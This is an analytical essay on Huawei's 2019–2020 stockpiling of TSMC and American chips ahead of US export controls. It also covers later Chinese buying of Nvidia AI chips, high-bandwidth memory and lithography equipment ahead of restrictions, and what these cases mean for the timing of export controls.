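# Huawei's 2020 chip stockpiling as a precedent for hoarding ahead of AI controls

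## The US rules of 2019 and 2020 and the time they left Huawei

Huawei is a Chinese maker of telecoms networks, phones and computing hardware. In 2019 and 2020 it bought chips well beyond its immediate needs because it expected US export controls to cut it off from Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the contract manufacturer that made its most advanced chips. The controls arrived in stages, and Huawei had a reserve to draw on after the last permitted shipments in September 2020. Stockpiling here means lawful buying of this sort, as distinct from evasion through smuggling or front companies. Analysts now cite the episode to argue that controls on AI hardware are less effective if buyers can anticipate them. How well it supports that argument depends partly on what the rules let Huawei buy, from whom, and until what date.

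Huawei's subsidiary HiSilicon designed these chips and TSMC made them. Counterpoint Research's *TSMC Caught in the Crossfire as US Renews Focus on Huawei* (2020) lists the main ones as Kirin processors for phones, Tiangang for 5G base stations, Kunpeng for servers and Ascend for AI. TSMC made most of them on its 7-nanometre process, and the next Kirin was to use the newer 5-nanometre process. Huawei accounted for about 10–15% of TSMC's business in 2019. Counterpoint attributed that share to urgent orders in response to the trade war, so some buying ahead had begun well before the decisive rule. TSMC in turn depended on American companies for most of its manufacturing equipment.

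### The Entity List and the gap it left

In May 2019 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces export controls, put Huawei on its Entity List. Nobody may send controlled goods to an organisation on that list without a licence. The BIS notice, *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019), named Huawei and 68 affiliates outside the United States, including HiSilicon, and set a presumption that BIS would refuse licences.

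BIS left Huawei almost no time to react. In its press release of 15 May 2019, BIS said the listing would take effect on publication in the Federal Register, the US government's journal of rules, which was due on 21 May. According to International Trade Insights (2019), BIS then moved the date forward to 16 May, when the text went on public display. National Law Review's *US Adds Huawei and Affiliates to Department of Commerce Entity List* suggested that BIS may have feared a rush to fill orders before 21 May. The notice did contain a savings clause, a provision that lets certain shipments already under way go ahead, often until a set date, but it covered only goods that were already on a carrier bound for a port on 16 May. BIS also included a savings clause in its November 2026 rule on remote access.

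All of this applied only to items "subject to the EAR", the Export Administration Regulations, and the chips that TSMC made for HiSilicon mostly fell outside them. The regulations covered US-made goods anywhere in the world. Under the de minimis rule, they also covered a foreign-made product if controlled US content made up more than a set share of it, which was 25% for exports to Huawei in China, according to FreightWaves' *US exporters attempt to head off new content restrictions*. The Foreign Direct Product Rule (FDPR) extended US controls to goods made abroad with US technology, software or equipment, whatever the goods contained. At the time, it generally applied only if both the US technology and the finished product were sensitive enough for national-security controls, according to Covington's *Commerce Department Amends Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule, Further Restricting Transfers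 to Huawei* (2020).

An ordinary phone processor met neither test. The American contribution to it was the design software HiSilicon used and the machines on TSMC's production line, and neither counted as content because neither ends up inside the chip. According to Hughes Hubbard's *BIS Introduces Significant Restrictions on Huawei* (2020), TSMC could go on supplying Huawei without a licence because this kept the US share small enough for the de minimis exception.

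### Public signs of a wider rule

US officials tried persuasion first. The Financial Times' *US urges Taiwan to curb chip exports to China* (3 November 2019) reported that Washington had repeatedly asked Taiwan's government over the previous year to restrain TSMC from selling to Huawei. *TSMC Denies US Pressure to Cut Huawei Chip Sales* (Yin, 2019) reported that TSMC had told the Chinese outlet Caixin it had not discussed the matter with either government and would keep shipping. Readers of these stories could tell that Washington wanted to restrict TSMC's sales to Huawei, but not what legal means it might use.

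On 29 November, *U.S. weighs new regulations to further restrict Huawei suppliers* (Alper and Freifeld, 2019) reported that officials were frustrated because the listing had not stopped Huawei's supplies, and were discussing broader versions of both the de minimis rule and the FDPR. The changes would let the United States regulate sales to Huawei of ordinary foreign-made goods, such as standard phone chips. Reuters's sources did not know how near a decision was, or whether the new rules would come gradually or suddenly. Still, the story was the first clear public sign of the control, because the FDPR was the rule that later stopped TSMC from supplying Huawei. It is therefore the natural start of the warning period, which is the time between the first public sign that a control is likely and the control's publication.

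On 6 December, trade associations wrote to Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross to object to changes in both rules. Caixin Global's *Huawei May Face New US Sales Limits and Tech Pushes Back* (2019), published on 19 December, said that officials might lower the content threshold from 25% to 10% as soon as January. BusinessLIVE's *US plans new rules to curtail US firms selling parts to Huawei* (2020) reported that this change had reached the White House budget office by 24 January, while the Commerce Department was still considering a separate regulation on direct products. *US reportedly moves to restrict all Huawei access to US chip tech*, also from early 2020, relayed a Wall Street Journal story that Huawei's chip suppliers would need a licence if they used American technology and equipment, which was very close to the eventual rule.

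The change to the content threshold, which much of this coverage concerned, stalled. Morrison Foerster's *The Commerce Department Modifies “Direct Product Rule”* connects this with a tweet in which President Trump worried about harm to US industry, whereas Covington understood that officials expected the change to have little effect. Either change would have called for the same precaution from a buyer in Huawei's position, which was to get chips from TSMC while that was legal. A buyer who believed the December reports would have planned for a cut-off in January and then had until May.

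### The rule of 15 May 2020

On 15 May 2020 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) amended the foreign direct product rule (FDPR) only for Huawei and its listed affiliates. Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross accused Huawei of undermining its 2019 listing through an "indigenization effort" that still depended on US technology, in a statement reproduced in Thompson Hine's *Commerce to Further Restrict Huawei's Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology and Software* (2020).

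The 2020 amendment (Federal Register, 2020) covered two kinds of foreign-made item when the supplier knew they were going to Huawei. The first was anything Huawei produced or developed with certain US software or technology, such as a chip design HiSilicon made with American design software. The second was a chip that a foreign factory made from a Huawei design, using equipment that was derived from US technology and essential to production. The share of US content no longer mattered. Nearly every advanced foundry (contract chip factory) used such equipment, so the amendment closed the route that the 2019 listing had left open.

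The savings clause treated the two kinds of item differently. Designs and similar items could still go to Huawei only if they were on the dock, on board or on their way on 15 May, under actual orders. Chips from a foreign factory could go without a licence if production had started before 15 May and the supplier shipped them by 14 September. Any chips still in Taiwan after that date needed a licence. The Commerce Department described the period as 120 days, but 15 May to 14 September is 122 days.

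This interval was the grace period, the time between a rule's publication and the date after which the covered shipments must stop. Publication here means the day BIS released the text, four days before the Federal Register printed it. The grace period's stated purpose was to spare foundries an immediate loss on wafers (the silicon discs from which they cut chips) that were already in process. BIS had worked out the length with producers. One commenter asked for an extension to 15 November to match what it called a more realistic production cycle, but BIS refused because no other producer had asked for more time.

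Huawei placed no new orders with TSMC during those 120 days, contrary to the common account. On TSMC's *Q2 2020 Earnings Call* (2020), held on 16 July, the company said that it had taken no new orders "or production starts" from Huawei since 15 May and planned to ship it no wafers after 14 September. This is TSMC's own statement, but the rule gives good reason to believe it. A wafer started on 16 May fell outside the savings clause, so TSMC could not have delivered the chips without a licence that BIS was presumed to refuse.

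The rule let TSMC fill an existing Huawei order only if it had begun production by 15 May. If Huawei had ordered wafers in April and TSMC had not started on them by that date, TSMC could not fill the order. Press reports described the arrangement more loosely. Caixin Global's *TSMC Cuts Off Computer Chip Sales to Huawei Under US Sanctions* (2020) and Frumusanu's *TSMC Confirms Halt to Huawei Shipments In September* (2020) both referred to completing existing orders by 14 September.

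The grace period only let Huawei receive chips already in production, and how many it received depended on what it had ordered in the months before. Frumusanu mentions widespread speculation that Huawei had placed very large orders ahead of the ban. An analyst on the TSMC call raised the same suspicion and asked how Huawei's purchases had been spread over the year, but TSMC would not discuss a specific customer.

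### Ready-made chips and the rule of 17 August 2020

The May rule also left a gap because it covered only chips that Huawei had helped design. A foreign company could still sell Huawei a standard chip, even one made on American equipment. *Commerce Simplifies—but Expands—the Foreign Direct Product Rule for Huawei* (Best, Dayanim and colleagues, 2020) confirms that selling such "off-the-shelf" products remained lawful. A phone maker could replace its own processor with another firm's, though its phones would be somewhat worse. Substitutes for Ascend or Tiangang would have been harder to find, because Huawei had built its AI and base-station hardware around its own designs.

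Here Huawei could place new orders until 17 August. A loophole period is the time during which a published rule leaves a known route legally open, and this one lasted 94 days.

BIS closed the gap after public comments on the May rule pointed it out. Its final rule, *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020), drops the condition about design and covers chips from a factory with the relevant US-derived equipment "no matter from whose design", whenever the supplier knows that Huawei is a party to the transaction or that the chip will go into something Huawei makes or buys. BIS also justified the change on grounds of fairness, because some foreign firms had been free to sell Huawei goods while competitors whose comparable products fell under US rules could not. A note extends the control to unfinished wafers. Best and colleagues read this as a message to foundries that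 might have thought they could still send them. BIS did promise to consider licences case by case for items that could support only equipment below the 5G level.

The August rule took effect on the day of its release and has its own savings clause. Chips whose production had started before 17 August could go to Huawei until 14 September, the same final date as under the May rule, which left 28 days. Best and colleagues noticed that this part of the clause does not require "actual orders". The May clause had no such requirement for factory-made chips either, but there it made little practical difference, since nobody starts making a HiSilicon design without an order from HiSilicon. A ready-made chip is another matter. A seller with standard chips in process or in a warehouse on 17 August could apparently accept an order from Huawei the following week and fill it lawfully, provided the goods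 left in time. (For the 38 affiliates that BIS added to the list that day the terms were stricter, and only goods already on their way could proceed.)

### The three periods in days

The 2019 listing also had a loophole period, by far the longest in the case. From 16 May 2019 to 15 May 2020, Huawei could order chips of its own design from TSMC in any quantity TSMC would make. For the last 168 of those 365 days, it was public knowledge from press reports that this route might close.

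| Period | From | To | Days | What Huawei could lawfully get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loophole in the 2019 listing | 16 May 2019 | 15 May 2020 | 365 | Its own designs from TSMC, on new orders |
| Warning before the May 2020 rule | 29 November 2019 | 15 May 2020 | 168 | The same |
| Grace under the May rule | 15 May 2020 | 14 September 2020 | 122 | Its own designs, if production began before 15 May |
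| Loophole in the May rule | 15 May 2020 | 17 August 2020 | 94 | Other firms' ready-made foreign chips, on new orders |
| Grace under the August rule | 17 August 2020 | 14 September 2020 | 28 | Ready-made foreign chips, if production began before 17 August |

The warning period is the least certain of these figures because it depends on what counts as a clear sign, whereas the other four rest on dates in the rules. Counting from the Financial Times story of 3 November gives 194 days. There is also a case for counting from the listing itself, since a company that BIS has just blacklisted can expect that more restrictions may follow. Huawei's urgent orders in 2019 suggest that it drew that conclusion.

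The periods also overlap, so adding up the column would count many days twice. Huawei had 290 days from the Reuters story to the last lawful shipment, but it could order more Kirin, Tiangang or Ascend chips only in the first 168. In the remaining 122 days, it could receive more of these chips only if they were already in production. A shorter grace period would have deprived Huawei of some of those last batches but would not have affected what TSMC had delivered before 15 May.

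## What Huawei stored and how long it lasted

When TSMC stopped shipping in September 2020, Huawei had three main reserves: American chips for servers and base stations, its own Tiangang chips for 5G base stations, and its own Kirin processors for phones. Huawei had run out of Kirin processors by the third quarter of 2022. The Tiangang chips probably lasted longer, but there is no reliable public figure for how long. Most of the numbers on these reserves come from anonymous sources or outside experts. Huawei's audited accounts are more reliable, but they do not separate chips from screens, optical parts and other purchases.

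### American chips

Huawei began stockpiling in late 2018, about six months before BIS put it on the Entity List. At the time of the listing, Notebookcheck relayed a Nikkei Asian Review report that Huawei had 6 to 12 months' worth of key parts and about three months' worth of less important ones. Huawei was also looking for three or four suppliers of each component, up from one or two.

A year later, Nikkei's sources gave a larger figure for the most important American chips, saying Huawei had enough for one and a half to two years, according to CnTechPost's *Huawei has stockpiled US chips for 2 years' use including Intel CPU* (2020). Huawei had concentrated on Intel's server CPUs and Xilinx's programmable chips, whose circuits customers can configure after manufacture. The sources called these the most essential components for Huawei's base-station and cloud businesses and saw no long-term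 alternative.

On that estimate, the stock would have run out between late 2021 and mid-2022. But the estimate holds only if Huawei kept using chips at the same rate and got no more of them, and neither was true. *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, calls the stockpile "enormous" but adds that Huawei could still buy many chips made outside the United States until August 2020, and less advanced ones under licence after that. CSIS cites a Reuters count of 113 licences, worth $61 billion, that US officials approved for Huawei's suppliers between November 2020 and April 2021, though a licence permits a sale and does not prove that it happened. Huawei also sold its Intel-based server business, which reduced its need for Intel processors. The American chips may therefore have lasted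 longer than Nikkei's sources expected.

Huawei probably spent less on this stock than one report suggests. Mayersen, in *Huawei has spent billions on a two-year stockpile of American chips*, reported that Huawei had spent over $23 billion on "essential components", but that figure looks like the value of the company's entire inventory. At the end of 2019 that inventory, including finished phones and half-built equipment, was worth about $24 billion at seven yuan to the dollar. Spending on American chips would have been only part of the total.

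### Tiangang chips for base stations

The main evidence on Tiangang is an October 2020 Bloomberg report, republished by TechCentral. Bloomberg's sources said TSMC began increasing output of the chip in late 2019. The orders were so large that TSMC executives wondered whether they had underestimated world demand. Only one source, who was anonymous, said TSMC had shipped more than two million of the chips by the September cut-off, and both Huawei and TSMC declined to comment.

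The timing is still plausible, because output rose around the time the press first reported on a wider rule. TSMC started no new work for Huawei after 15 May 2020, so Huawei must have ordered these chips before then.

Two million processors would have covered only three days of Huawei's phone shipments, which came to about 240 million in 2019, or roughly 660,000 a day. Base stations sell in far smaller numbers. Chinese carriers had built 690,000 5G stations in the year or so since 5G's commercial launch, and Huawei had won more than half of the state-owned carriers' 5G orders in 2020. A manufacturer can also keep selling a base station with the same chip for several years, while buyers of expensive phones expect a new processor every year.

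How long the stock would last depends mainly on how many Tiangang chips each station needs. If Huawei supplied 345,000 stations a year, half of the 690,000, two million chips would last nearly six years at one per station, just under two years at three, and less than one year at six. A station may need more than one, because it can have several antenna units, each with its own chips. The rate of construction and Huawei's sales outside China would also affect how long the stock lasted.

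Huawei told Chinese carriers that its stock could support construction "in 2021 and beyond", according to Bloomberg's sources. Guo Ping, then its rotating chairman, said in September 2020 that the company had "sufficient" inventory for communications equipment but was looking for supplies for phones. Huawei needed to reassure its customers when it made both statements. Fortune had reported in August that Brady Wang, an analyst at Counterpoint, expected Huawei to lose the 5G market "very fast" if it could not get chips from TSMC, and that customers might leave if Huawei could not promise future maintenance.

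Huawei's stockpile of the main chip let it keep making 5G stations, but they were somewhat worse and Huawei earned less on them. Bloomberg's sources said Huawei was short of secondary components and had turned to less sophisticated Chinese ones, which could make the stations use more electricity. A typical 5G station already consumed about four times as much power as a 4G one. Huawei promised to pay carriers part of the extra cost.

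### Kirin processors and the phone business

On 7 August 2020, Richard Yu, the head of Huawei's consumer business, said at an industry event in Shenzhen that production of high-end Kirin chips would stop on 15 September. Fortune quoted him as saying that "this year may be the last generation of Huawei Kirin high-end chips". Analysts then thought Huawei might switch to processors from the Taiwanese designer MediaTek, but BIS blocked that option too on 17 August.

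The usual figure for Huawei's stock of its newest processor, the Kirin 9000, is about 10 million. It comes from a telecoms expert cited by the Chinese newspaper Global Times on 6 September 2020, who thought the stock would support shipments for about half a year. Peter Richardson, an analyst at Counterpoint Research, responded to the claim by saying he expected "a limited run" of the Mate 40, the phone that used the chip. He pointed out that 10 million chips would make 10 million phones only if Huawei had all the other parts.

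At Huawei's 2019 rate of 240 million phones a year, 10 million processors would have lasted 15 days. The expert's estimate of half a year implies sales of about 1.7 million a month, or 20 million a year, a twelfth of the 2019 volume. Both are reasonable descriptions of the stock, which could supply one expensive model for months but could not keep Huawei among the world's largest phone makers. A claim that a company has "six months of chips" is therefore of little use without the number of products it intends to make.

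Huawei chose to make fewer phones, and in late 2020 it sold Honor, its budget phone brand. CSIS says that selling Honor and its server business let Huawei keep its chips for network equipment and premium phones. In March 2021, Neil Shah of Counterpoint estimated that the stock would run out that quarter or the next, though the Honor sale might stretch it a little further (Barrett, 2021, *Huawei's plan to stockpile chips didn't pay off*).

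Counterpoint's data show that HiSilicon had 16% of the world market for phone processors in the second quarter of 2020. Asia Times gives its share as 3% a year later and 1% in the second quarter of 2022. By the third quarter of that year it was zero, and Counterpoint concluded from its checks and sales data that Huawei had used up its HiSilicon stock, as TechNode (2022) also reported. The last chips appeared in phones over a year later than Shah had predicted. But he was about right on when the stock would stop supporting a large business, since HiSilicon had lost most of its share by mid-2021.

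Sales also fell because Google withdrew its Android services from new Huawei phones after the Entity List decision in May 2019, and buyers outside China lost interest. According to Barrett, Huawei's international phone shipments fell 41% in the fourth quarter of 2020 from a year earlier. Lower sales abroad made the chips last longer, so not all of the two years between the cut-off and the end of the stock can be credited to stockpiling.

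CSIS reports that by early 2023 Huawei hoped to sell 30 million phones that year, 88% fewer than in 2019. Part of that drop came from the sale of Honor, whose phones no longer counted as Huawei's. But Huawei still lost most of its phone business within three years, despite having spent well over a year stockpiling chips.

### What the accounts show

Huawei's inventories rose 73%, from CNY96.5 billion at the end of 2018 to CNY167.4 billion a year later, according to its *Annual Report 2019*. Revenue grew 19% in the same year. Most of the build-up in total inventories therefore came before the May 2020 rule.

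Huawei kept stockpiling parts in 2020, although its total inventory hardly changed. Huawei's *Annual Report 2020* shows that raw materials, the category that includes unused chips, rose by 52%, while finished goods fell by a third as the company sold what it had made. The total slightly understates what Huawei held, because the company had moved Honor's stock into a separate line for assets awaiting sale.

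| End of year | All inventories (CNY billion) | Raw materials (CNY billion) | Finished goods (CNY billion) | Raw materials, in days of that year's sales at cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 96.5 | 35.4 | 26.3 | 34 |
| 2019 | 167.4 | 58.5 | 52.2 | 47 |
| 2020 | 167.7 | 89.2 | 34.4 | 71 |
| 2021 | 161.3 | 91.6 | 30.6 | 133 |

The last column divides raw materials by the cost of the goods Huawei sold in the same year. This ratio is rough, because the cost of a finished product includes more than its parts. It nearly doubled in 2021, mostly because Huawei sold much less. Huawei's *Annual Report 2021* records a 28.6% fall in revenue, mainly in the consumer business. Raw materials did not decline that year, even as the Kirin stock was running down. Huawei evidently kept buying other parts, and the accounts cannot show when any particular chip ran out.

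They do show one cost of stockpiling. Huawei wrote down CNY11.3 billion of inventory in 2020, up from CNY3.8 billion in 2019 and almost nothing in 2018. The write-downs included materials and half-finished goods that the US rules might stop it from using. At the end of 2020 it had also set aside CNY15.4 billion for losses on purchase contracts that it could not cancel. This is Richardson's point about the Mate 40 on a larger scale, since a store of screens or memory is worth little to a phone maker that has run out of processors.

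The effect on cash is harder to establish. Barrett attributes a 61.5% fall in Huawei's operating cash flow in 2020 to the rush for chips. Huawei attributes it to investment in cloud and research, higher depreciation and lower accounts payable. The drop in accounts payable may partly reconcile the two explanations. Huawei's debts to suppliers rose by CNY45 billion in 2019 and fell by CNY63 billion in 2020, so some of the cash Huawei spent in 2020 probably paid for stock delivered in 2019.

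### The Mate 60 Pro

On 29 August 2023 Huawei launched the Mate 60 Pro, a 5G phone with a new HiSilicon processor. Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's most advanced contract chipmaker, made the processor on a 7-nanometre process. CSIS reports that Huawei then raised its 2023 sales forecast to about 40 million phones, half of them with the new chip, and aimed for 60 million in 2024. Huawei was one of the few brands to grow in the phone market's weakest third quarter in a decade, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Global Smartphone Market Reaches its Lowest Q3 Levels in a Decade*.

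The dates suggest that the stockpile of phone processors did not give Huawei the time it needed for this return. The Kirin stock ran out by the third quarter of 2022 and the new phone came about a year later, leaving Huawei with no HiSilicon processors to sell in between. SMIC's ability to make the chip ended that gap. SMIC had been working on the process since at least early 2020, and by July 2022 at the latest it was selling simpler 7-nanometre chips for cryptocurrency mining. It would very probably have reached the same point if Huawei had stored no Kirin chips.

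SMIC also had foreign help that did not depend on Huawei's stock. Fortune (2024) reported that SMIC used American chipmaking equipment to produce the processor. CSIS argues that the earlier controls on SMIC were badly drafted because they were strictest on equipment "uniquely required" for advanced chips, and most machines that make advanced chips can also make older ones. Huawei's own contribution was considerable. Nikkei Asia's *Inside Huawei's mission to boost China's tech prowess* describes how Huawei hired hundreds of engineers with experience at TSMC, Intel and the big equipment makers, and supported Chinese chip companies.

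There is a better case that the base-station stock helped indirectly, by making it easier to fund the return that SMIC made possible. Huawei's revenue from carriers was almost unchanged in 2020, at CNY302.6 billion. The company spent about CNY142 billion on research in both 2020 and 2021, even though total revenue fell by more than a quarter between those years, and CSIS sees no significant erosion in HiSilicon's design work. Without Tiangang chips, Huawei might have lost much of the network business that helped pay for HiSilicon's designers. But it also had CNY357 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of 2020 and made a large gain from selling businesses in 2021, so it could probably have kept HiSilicon going for some years anyway.

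### Ascend chips for AI

Huawei's AI chips are the closest parallel to today's controls. Its lawful stockpile of them, whatever TSMC had delivered by 14 September 2020, seems to have done little. Before the cut-off, Huawei was well placed to challenge Nvidia in China. It planned to produce a 7-nanometre AI chip at TSMC in 2020, and the Chinese government was telling its agencies and many state companies to replace foreign technology within three years. According to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, the 2020 rules left Huawei unable to meet demand for its Ascend chips, and Nvidia benefited.

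Huawei later evaded US export controls to get a much larger supply from TSMC. Government officials told CSIS that TSMC had made more than two million Ascend 910B dies for front companies acting for Huawei. A die is the unpackaged piece of silicon that carries a chip's circuits. The newer Ascend 910C uses two of these dies, so two million would make a million chips. CSIS's industry sources said about three-quarters survived packaging, which would leave roughly 750,000. Each chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which Huawei had to buy separately.

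Zafar's *TSMC Breaks Silence On Reports It Shipped Advanced AI Chips* reports TSMC's statement that it has shipped nothing to Huawei since September 2020. That is compatible with the officials' account if TSMC did not know who its real customer was. Zafar also wrote that, according to CSIS, Huawei had obtained the dies before the sanctions, but CSIS reports the opposite. The mistake matters for anyone who uses Huawei as a precedent, because a purchase of two million AI dies before September 2020 would be the best available example of a buyer defeating a control by acting early. Since TSMC made the dies years after the cut-off, they are evidence about enforcement, and a shorter warning period in 2020 would not have stopped Huawei from getting them.

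## Chinese purchases ahead of controls on AI chips, memory and equipment

Since 2022, Chinese companies have bought large quantities of AI chips, memory and chipmaking machines ahead of export restrictions by the United States or its allies. The evidence of stockpiling is best for memory and some of the machines, because buyers acquired more than they could use at the time. Purchases of Nvidia's AI chips are harder to identify as stockpiling, because Chinese companies also had urgent uses for them.

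### Nvidia's A800 and H800

On 7 October 2022, BIS restricted exports to China of AI chips that exceeded two thresholds, one for processing power and one for interconnect speed, the rate at which chips exchange data. A chip that stayed below either threshold remained legal to export. Officials knew the rule would block Nvidia's A100 and its upcoming H100. They assumed Nvidia would need years to develop a chip that exceeded only one threshold, according to *DeepSeek*, 2025 testimony to a House subcommittee by Gregory Allen, who directs the AI centre at CSIS.

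Nvidia quickly adapted its existing chips for legal sale in China. It builds its chips so that it can work around manufacturing defects afterwards, and it used the same mechanism to blow fuses on A100s and slow their interconnect. The resulting chip, the A800, kept the A100's full processing power. Nvidia degraded the H100 in a similar way to make the H800.

Former officials told Allen that the government had understood by December 2022 that the rule would not work as intended. BIS changed the thresholds only in October 2023, some ten months later and about four months after the Wall Street Journal reported that it was considering new limits. The warning period mattered little, because the loophole let Chinese companies lawfully buy the chips for about a year, whether or not they expected new limits.

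Nobody has published an exact count of the chips sold. Nvidia's disclosed sales to China between the end of October 2022 and the end of October 2023 exceeded $9 billion, but that figure covers all its products. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in *China AI and Semiconductors Rise* that Chinese buyers had bought hundreds of thousands of the two chips by the autumn of 2023.

### High-bandwidth memory

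High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is stacked memory that supplies data fast enough to keep an AI chip working. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States dominate the market. Until December 2024, the United States had no country-wide restriction on selling HBM to China.

Reuters reported in late July 2024 that the next US package of export controls would probably cover high-bandwidth memory (HBM). A week later it reported that Huawei, Baidu and several startups were already stockpiling Samsung's HBM because they expected the curbs, and had been buying more since early that year (Dawn, *Chinese firms stockpile high-end Samsung chips as they await new US curbs*, 2024). China accounted for about 30% of Samsung's HBM revenue in the first half of 2024, according to another version of the story (Dubai Eye 103.8, *Chinese firms stockpile Samsung chips ahead of US ruling*).

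Reuters's sources expected the rule in August. It came on 2 December, a few days after Fortune's *US preps China chip curbs that stop short of early proposals* (2024) described it in some detail, and sellers had until 31 December to comply. Buyers therefore had about four months' warning and a 29-day grace period.

*Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), also published by SemiAnalysis, gives the fullest estimate of what they bought. It puts China's total at 13 million stacks, enough for 1.6 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips. Samsung supplied 11.4 million of the stacks directly, including 7 million between the rule's publication and the compliance date. The 7 million figure may be too high for a single month. The article describes Samsung as exporting all it could "in that one quarter", so some of those stacks may have left before December.

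Even so, the grace period seems to have mattered far more than Huawei's did in 2020, when TSMC could deliver only chips already in production. Patel and colleagues argue that Samsung was able to ship so much because officials and the press had signalled the restriction for months.

Baidu's purchases for its own use were lawful, but Huawei's share probably included some evasion of existing controls, which is not stockpiling in the strict sense. Under the August 2020 rule, Samsung already needed a licence to knowingly sell to Huawei. Patel and colleagues report that Samsung sold HBM to Chinese customers who passed it on to Huawei. According to TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm, CSIS also suspects that Huawei bought part of its HBM through shell companies.

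The HBM is now expected to last longer than first estimated. CSIS's sources said Huawei thought it had enough for a full year's production. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected China to run short by the end of that year. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2026 that the stockpile had exceeded 10 million stacks and that Huawei had used much of it in 2025. Epoch expected the rest to run out during 2026. The remaining HBM and the HBM smuggled in 2025 could together still support about 430,000 Ascend 910Cs.

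Huawei also reduced its need for HBM. Epoch AI estimates that half of the 1.5 million Ascend chips Huawei will make in 2026 will use a slower kind of memory that Chinese companies can already produce in volume. These chips have only half the memory bandwidth of the 910C, so Huawei intends them for the stage of running an AI model that depends least on bandwidth. Chinese-made HBM would support only about 240,000 chips that year. The stockpiled HBM thus covered 2025 and part of 2026, while Chinese HBM production was still very small.

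Huawei also needed dies to attach the HBM to. Patel and colleagues estimate that it obtained 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC by evading export controls, more than the two million that officials had reported to CSIS. Each 910C uses two dies, so 2.9 million is enough for about 1.45 million chips, close to the number the HBM could supply.

### Chipmaking equipment

China's purchases from the five leading makers of chipmaking equipment reached $38 billion in 2024, up 66% from 2022, according to *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a report by the House Select Committee on the CCP. China accounted for 39% of the five companies' combined revenue. The five include ASML, the Dutch company that dominates the market for lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon.

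Chinese companies could buy so much partly because the United States and its allies imposed controls at different times. The US rule of October 2022 showed which machines Washington wanted to keep from China. The Dutch government published its own controls on advanced lithography at the end of June 2023, and they took effect on 1 September, almost eleven months after the American ones. Even then, ASML said it held Dutch licences to keep shipping the restricted machines to China until the end of the year. Patel and colleagues describe such delays as regular, with Japan and the Netherlands matching US controls six months late or never while Chinese companies place rush orders.

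Trade data from 2023 fit that account. SemiWiki reported that China accounted for 46% of ASML's revenue in the third quarter and 48% of revenue at the American company Lam Research. Sander Tordoir, an economist quoted in the Centre for European Reform's *China's soaring Dutch imports signal stockpiling of ASML kit*, attributed a surge in China's imports from the Netherlands to companies buying from ASML ahead of controls.

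The chipmaker SMIC bought equipment well ahead of its needs. Industry sources told Allen that by December 2024 it had enough ASML machines to produce 85,000 advanced wafers a month, and had reportedly acquired them before the Dutch controls. But SMIC could not use all that capacity because it lacked American machines for other steps such as etching and inspection.

Two smaller Chinese chipmakers, SiEn and Pensun, had those machines. They had told American suppliers that they would make only less advanced chips and were not affiliated with Huawei, which often meant that the suppliers needed no licence. According to Allen's sources, the two companies expected further controls, so they bought more machines than their customers' orders required and never used some of them.

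SiEn and Pensun sold equipment to SMIC in a deal completed in early 2025. SMIC then expected to reach 50,000 7-nanometre wafers a month by the end of that year. This is the clearest example of stockpiling among the later cases, since the machines stood idle until another company needed them. It also shows how equipment stockpiled legally can later be used to evade controls. Moving a restricted machine to an advanced factory requires a new licence, and SMIC was already breaking US rules by using American equipment for 7-nanometre chips.

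CXMT, China's leading maker of DRAM (ordinary computer memory), is a less clear case. Patel and colleagues say that it stockpiled years' worth of machines in 2024 because it expected BIS to put it on the Entity List, which BIS did not do. But CXMT was also growing very fast, so many of the machines must have gone straight into production. Allen's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* (CSIS, December 2024) cites a report that CXMT's capacity rose from 70,000 wafers a month in 2022 to 200,000 in 2024.

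In September 2026, press reports said that the memory makers CXMT and YMTC had bought enough lithography machines for three years. These reports trace back to one source, the Financial Times. TNW's *China's answer to ASML runs on Zeiss lenses, Financial Times reports* repeats the claim in a summary of an article by Eleanor Olcott and Zijing Wu, and *中國國產DUV還沒問世！兩大廠商驚曝囤積ASML曝光機三年用量* (2026), in the Taiwanese daily Liberty Times (自由時報), credits the Financial Times.

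The claim also covers only two companies, one type of machine and three years of planned expansion. It does not mean that either company could manage for three years without other foreign equipment, spare parts or servicing.

In October, *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking* (Shilov, 2026) gave a larger figure, and reported that 270 of the 343 machines were ASML models capable of making 7-nanometre chips. Immersion DUV machines print circuits with deep ultraviolet light shone through water, and are the most advanced lithography machines China has been able to buy. The total doesn't show how many machines are in reserve. Some are certainly in use, since CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* says that China made its 7-nanometre chips on ASML machines bought before the restrictions.

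If Chinese companies bought early, their later purchases should fall, and ASML's figures are consistent with that. China's share of its revenue fell from 41% in 2024 to 33% in 2025, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Kína több száz ASML-rendszert vásárolt az elmúlt években* (2026). By the second quarter of 2026, China accounted for 14% of ASML's system sales, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Backs China's DUV Drive, with 12 Systems Targeted by End-2026* (2026). This is only weak support, because China's share can also fall when customers elsewhere buy more.

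### Nvidia's H20

Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with the October 2023 thresholds. CSIS reports that the company at one point expected to sell more than a million H20s in China in 2024, for $12 billion. Demand then seemed to weaken. Nvidia reportedly stopped taking new orders in August 2024, while Chinese companies were looking to Huawei's Ascend chips or designing their own, and Beijing was telling them to buy less from Nvidia.

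By December 2024, a researcher at Epoch AI had publicly recommended banning the H20. Bloomberg reported in late January 2025 that Trump administration officials were discussing a ban. Orders for the chip rose sharply in the same months. The Information reported that ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and other Chinese companies ordered at least $16 billion of H20s in the first three months of 2025.

On 9 April, the US government told Nvidia that it now needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, with no grace period. According to its accounts, Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before the restriction and could not ship another $2.5 billion. Chinese companies therefore received much less than the $16 billion of chips they had reportedly ordered, so that figure is not the size of a stockpile.

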